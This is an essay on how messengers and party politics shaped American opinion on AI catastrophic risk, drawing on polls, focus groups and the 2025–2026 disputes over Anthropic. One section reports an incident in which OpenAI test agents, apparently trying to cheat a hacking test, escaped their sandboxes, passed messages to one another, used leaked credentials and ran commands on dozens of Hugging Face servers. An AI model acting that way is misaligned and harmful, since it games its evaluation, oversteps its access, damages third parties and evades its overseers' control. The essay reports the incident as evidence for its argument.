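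People readily say they are concerned about AI when a pollster suggests the danger, but they are much less likely to mention it when they have to think of dangers themselves. Before seeing any media item, only 6.9% of the observatory's participants in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 listed AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. ChatGPT and the pause letter could both have contributed to the increase, though the second sample had no Dutch participants. In the five-country poll of June 2025, people still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

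These results about the public don't carry over to machine learning researchers. The public hardly cared whether a scientist or a journalist was speaking, but the economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment did respond to names, and machine learning researchers may too. Researchers could care more or less about the speaker than other people do, because they can check some claims themselves, they know which speakers have done good work, and a warning about their own field may threaten their careers or self-respect. Brodeur and colleagues' participants never learned the scientist's name, but a researcher who reads a warning by Hinton may have built on his papers for years.

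## Did the messengers make AI risk a partisan issue?

In 2025 and 2026, American politicians argued about AI risk much more bitterly than voters did, and their arguments were largely about the people giving the warnings. An issue becomes politically coded when people associate it with one party because of who speaks for it, as many Americans do with climate change. Voters can then dismiss a warning because the other side's politicians repeat it, without considering whether it is true. Walter and colleagues found little politicisation of AI in 2025, but most of the politicians' arguments came later.

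### From "bootleggers" to "hoax"

The suspicion that company heads warn about AI to get favourable rules did not begin as a partisan one. In June 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely feared the technology, and "bootleggers", who expected to profit from restrictions. The terms refer to America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists had campaigned for and smugglers profited from. Ng and LeCun made similar accusations that autumn. Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and LeCun has often criticised Donald Trump.

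Republican politicians then took up the argument that AI rules would favor large companies. JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe the terrible dangers of AI. He worried that rules written under pressure from these executives would help their companies and not consumers. As vice-president, he repeated the point at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, also argued that heavy rules would suit the largest firms. He preferred the Clinton administration's light-touch approach to the early internet.

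Someone can share Vance's view of the companies' motives and still worry about AI, as Vance himself seemed to. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a forecast of runaway AI co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had been ready to give up his shares. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

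Musk's politics also made it harder to treat AI risk as a left-wing worry. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, spent more than $250 million to help him and other Republicans, and ran a cost-cutting office in the new administration until May 2025. For most of a year, the most famous person warning about AI was one of the president's closest allies. This had little visible effect on policy. Soon after taking office, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight and asked for a plan to keep America dominant in AI (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). If Republican voters took their opinions on AI from Musk, his alliance with Trump should have made them more worried, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

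The attack on Anthropic in October 2025 was more personal. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, quoted Clark's post in his reply (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

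The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called this "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Sacks then accused the company of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. American conservatives use "woke" for left-wing views on subjects like race and gender, so the label moved the argument well away from whether anyone can control a very capable machine.

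On 21 October, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, calling the effects of AI on society "a matter of policy over politics". He praised Vance's recent remarks on maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He pointed to Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department of War and said the company had hired both Republicans and Democrats. To answer the charge of bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its competitors. The technology site 404 Media covered the statement under the headline *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*.

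Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks treated the endorsement as proof of the company's loyalties. Amodei had also supported Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent, in 2024. Hoffman's endorsement and Amodei's support for Harris gave Republicans who disliked the warnings a reason to see them as Democratic, though neither is evidence about AI.

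The conflict grew in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. That dispute was about how the government may use AI today, not about extinction. In June the administration, which had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI, banned two of the company's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards against hacking. According to Garekar, it had to use export controls because America has no law specific to AI safety.

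Sacks, who had by then left the government, continued the argument in August, mocking the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. His more serious point, which Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* was that Amodei considers the most capable AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize". People on the left who distrust large companies could easily agree with Sacks.

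Trump responded fairly mildly the day after Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown, telling reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he went much further, writing, "I am the Hoax Buster". He compared the fear of AI taking control to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, 2026, *Truth Social posts*). He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, which he included in a list of hoaxes alongside the Russia investigation and his own impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

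Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Now Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (a campaign to manipulate opinion).

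Trump and Sacks gave incompatible reasons for disbelieving the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought they wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. If Trump was right that regulation would ruin the companies, their request for it is a reason to take the warning more seriously, since a company is unlikely to ask for ruinous rules to prevent an imaginary danger. Sacks also suggested that the companies feared "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a very damaging cyberattack. That motive would be selfish, but it makes sense only if the products could do serious damage.

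### Warnings from the right, the left and the Vatican

Some of the strongest warnings came from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, has said for years on his podcast that technologists want to replace humans. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing by September 2026 to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz.

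Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that AI was one reason he had chosen his name. Leo XIII had written about the rights of workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as a similar upheaval with consequences for human dignity, justice and labour. His worries were therefore closer to Sanders's than to Hinton's.

None of these people is an AI scientist, and they learned about the technical danger from mostly the same researchers, so their agreement adds little evidence that the danger is real. Their warnings more likely serve as elite cues. A conservative who hears Bannon warn about superintelligence learns that it is acceptable for conservatives to worry about it.

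The Future of Life Institute tried to use this effect in its superintelligence statement of 22 October 2025, published the day after Amodei's reply to Sacks. The statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's highest-ranking officer, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. None of the heads of the frontier companies signed.

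The organisers had gathered names from across politics, so we can't use the list to judge how common such agreement is. Its effect on readers is also uncertain, because most Americans could find someone on it they admired and someone they couldn't stand, and nobody seems to have tested which name influences them more.

Votes in Congress are better evidence than signatures, because each senator has to choose a side. In the summer of 2025 Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, and Cruz ultimately voted with the majority. Amodei cited the vote as evidence that opposition to the moratorium was bipartisan. Senators' reasons included states' rights and the protection of children and musicians, so most of the 99 were probably not motivated by concern about extinction.

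After Trump's "hoax" posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). They were a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but Republicans seldom contradict Trump so openly.

British politicians have divided less along party lines. In late 2025 more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament, from several parties, backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included a former Labour defence secretary and a former Conservative environment minister. ControlAI, the nonprofit that organised the campaign, had approached them one by one, so the number reflects its persistence more than opinion across Parliament. But their support does suggest that British politicians could back such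 rules without departing from their party's line.

### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

The AI industry's political spending did not divide neatly by party either. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of state laws.

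Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival group, Public First, that November to support candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Both networks have separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates, which suggests that their donors think they can find support in either party.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York's legislature. Although the dispute was about AI policy, one of the group's early advertisements left out AI and attacked him over a former employer's work for the immigration authorities, a subject more likely to anger Democratic primary voters. Donors who had supported Trump were helping to pay for an attack on a Democrat from the left.

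These donations could still make the messengers seem more political. A critic who suspects that Anthropic warns about AI to influence legislation can now point to $20 million spent on elections. OpenAI's critics can point to Brockman's donations, though he gave the money personally.

Many voters encountered AI in the campaign through a more local issue, the large data centres companies were building to run it. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites polling that put Republican opposition to data centres at 47%, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that Democrats had invented the backlash. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without thinking about extinction at all.

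### Executives' names and a real incident

Focus groups provide the most direct evidence on how messengers affect voters of different politics. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each part of a script. The script argued for safety rules and cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as evidence that catastrophe was possible.

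Liberals found that argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For a second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three names with a description of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engagious reports that the new version had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

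OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what happened. The company was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to find a hidden code by exploiting a flaw in a program. Some of the tasks may have been impossible: no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898. The agents rarely gave up, and the incident developed in stages:

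1. Agents that were meant to work alone began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that stores software packages.
2. They exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet, and some looked for the answers there.
3. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them.
4. Over the next few days, agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they hoped to find material related to the test.
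5. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Most already had the code, but they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had got it. They gained no extra marks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in 2016, using the example of a robot covering up a mess. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The admission was embarrassing, and it is more credible than a general warning because outsiders could check it. Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

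Engagious concluded that a real example made catastrophic risk plausible in a way that executives' warnings had not. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned participants to a script, and the sessions took place weeks apart. Engagious had also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which participants did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The August version also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and an audience may relax when a speaker raises its main objection first. These changes could account for part of the improvement.

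The July result is also hard to interpret because the script named all three executives together. If conservatives simply followed their party, Musk should have appealed to them more than the others, since he had campaigned for Trump. They may distrust technology executives in general, or have disliked Altman and Amodei enough to outweigh Musk's appeal. Engagious did not test Hinton, Hawley or the pope as messengers. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to hear the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither, in scripts that are otherwise identical.

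In both rounds, conservatives doubted government more than liberals did. Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures, such as a way to turn an AI off in a crisis, to more regulation in general. In July, participants supported the six measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America placed on itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

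### How voters divided

Polls that report results by party let us compare voters over several years, though the polls ask different questions. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county and town officials in 2022 and again in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey of the public. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from the two days after Trump's "hoax" posts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults later that month by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

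| Date | Source | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2022 | Hatz and colleagues (local officials) | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Spring 2023 | Hatz and colleagues (local officials) | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
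| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, reported by Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The first two rows are comparable because Hatz and colleagues asked the same question in both surveys. The gap between the parties halved in a year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the second coincided with the extinction statement. ChatGPT may explain the change, but the new messengers clearly did not drive Republican officials away from regulation at the time.

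Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, that difference had disappeared.

The last row is the best evidence that partisan division is growing. In about four months, the gap between the parties in the share saying AI is moving too fast grew from 5 points to 22, as that share fell 12 points among Republicans and rose 5 among Democrats. This would fit Republicans starting to follow Trump and Democrats reacting against him. But the two figures come from different pollsters. About one in ten people in YouGov's poll chose none of the three speeds, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's chose one, so the pollsters probably asked the question differently. The parties also differed somewhat before Trump's posts. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful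 development, but Democrats favored a slower pace more than Republicans did.

The poll taken straight after the posts shows that Trump had limited influence, at least at first. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation before safety. When asked what Trump prioritised, 42% said innovation and 28% said safety. At least 15% of Republicans must have preferred safety while thinking that Trump preferred innovation. Although 77% approved of him as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Two days may have been too short for his message to change opinions, but many of his supporters did not seem to regard AI as a question of loyalty.

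### Division over the danger or over the rules?

Democrats and Republicans agree more about the dangers of AI than about what to do about them. Hatz and colleagues found that officials from both parties expected mostly similar harms and benefits from AI, but that Democrats consistently wanted more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

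Even the 22-point gap on speed may partly reflect these other priorities. A Republican who wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to accept a fast pace even if they think AI is dangerous. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

Opinions about regulation also seem to depend on who is in power. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Democrats presumably doubted that Trump's administration would regulate AI well, rather than opposing regulation in principle. The difference could easily reverse under a Democratic president, unlike a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

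Trust in business may also affect how voters respond to warnings from company heads. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and that Republicans were the most trusting group. Someone who trusts companies to behave responsibly has less reason to think that catastrophe is likely, even if an executive warns of it. Republicans' greater trust may therefore be consistent with the conservatives in the focus groups not believing Musk, Altman and Amodei.

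So far, neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Both shares were smaller than for any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on it, called AI "up for grabs". *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in September. In an AP-NORC poll, Democrats led by 23% to 21%, a statistical tie, and 39% trusted neither party.

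Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a polling project that leans Democratic, found a small Democratic advantage in early October. It also found that AI's net favourability had risen from −9 points to +1 in a month, and that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. Trump's enthusiasm may have contributed to the rise, but so may good news about AI's uses. People can also like current chatbots and still fear the systems that come after them.

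### Did the quarrel affect researchers?

Nobody seems to have asked machine learning researchers whether Trump, Sacks or Bannon changed their view of AI risk. AI Impacts' latest published survey is from 2023, and O'Donovan and colleagues ran theirs in mid-2024, before the worst of the dispute. More than half of the researchers in the 2026 survey that Sandle describes favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that year's incidents could explain this even if politics had no effect.

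Some researchers held their views for reasons unconnected with party. LeCun, for example, alleged regulatory capture two years before Sacks did, so in that case researchers and investors seem to have influenced politicians rather than the other way around. In July 2026, after nine months of attacks on Anthropic, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed the letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Many of them worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they evidently didn't see the cause as Anthropic's alone.

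Associating AI risk with one party could also make researchers more likely to accept the warnings. American academics mostly vote Democratic, and some may take AI risk more seriously because Trump calls it a hoax, just as some Republicans trusted *Nature* less after it endorsed Biden. Agreement with the warnings would then increase without anyone finding the arguments more convincing.

Politics has changed some of the language used to describe AI safety research. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that sets technical standards, removed the term "AI safety" from its instructions to outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher who wants federal money may now describe a safety project as work on security or reliability. Counting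 how often papers mention "safety" would then make concern seem to fall when only the wording had changed.

Comparing countries would be a rough test of whether politics has affected researchers' beliefs about AI risk. Researchers in the United States have heard far more about Sacks and "woke AI" than those in Germany or Japan, but all of them read the same papers and use the same models. If American partisanship has affected beliefs, estimates of the risk should have changed differently among American researchers than among those elsewhere since 2025.
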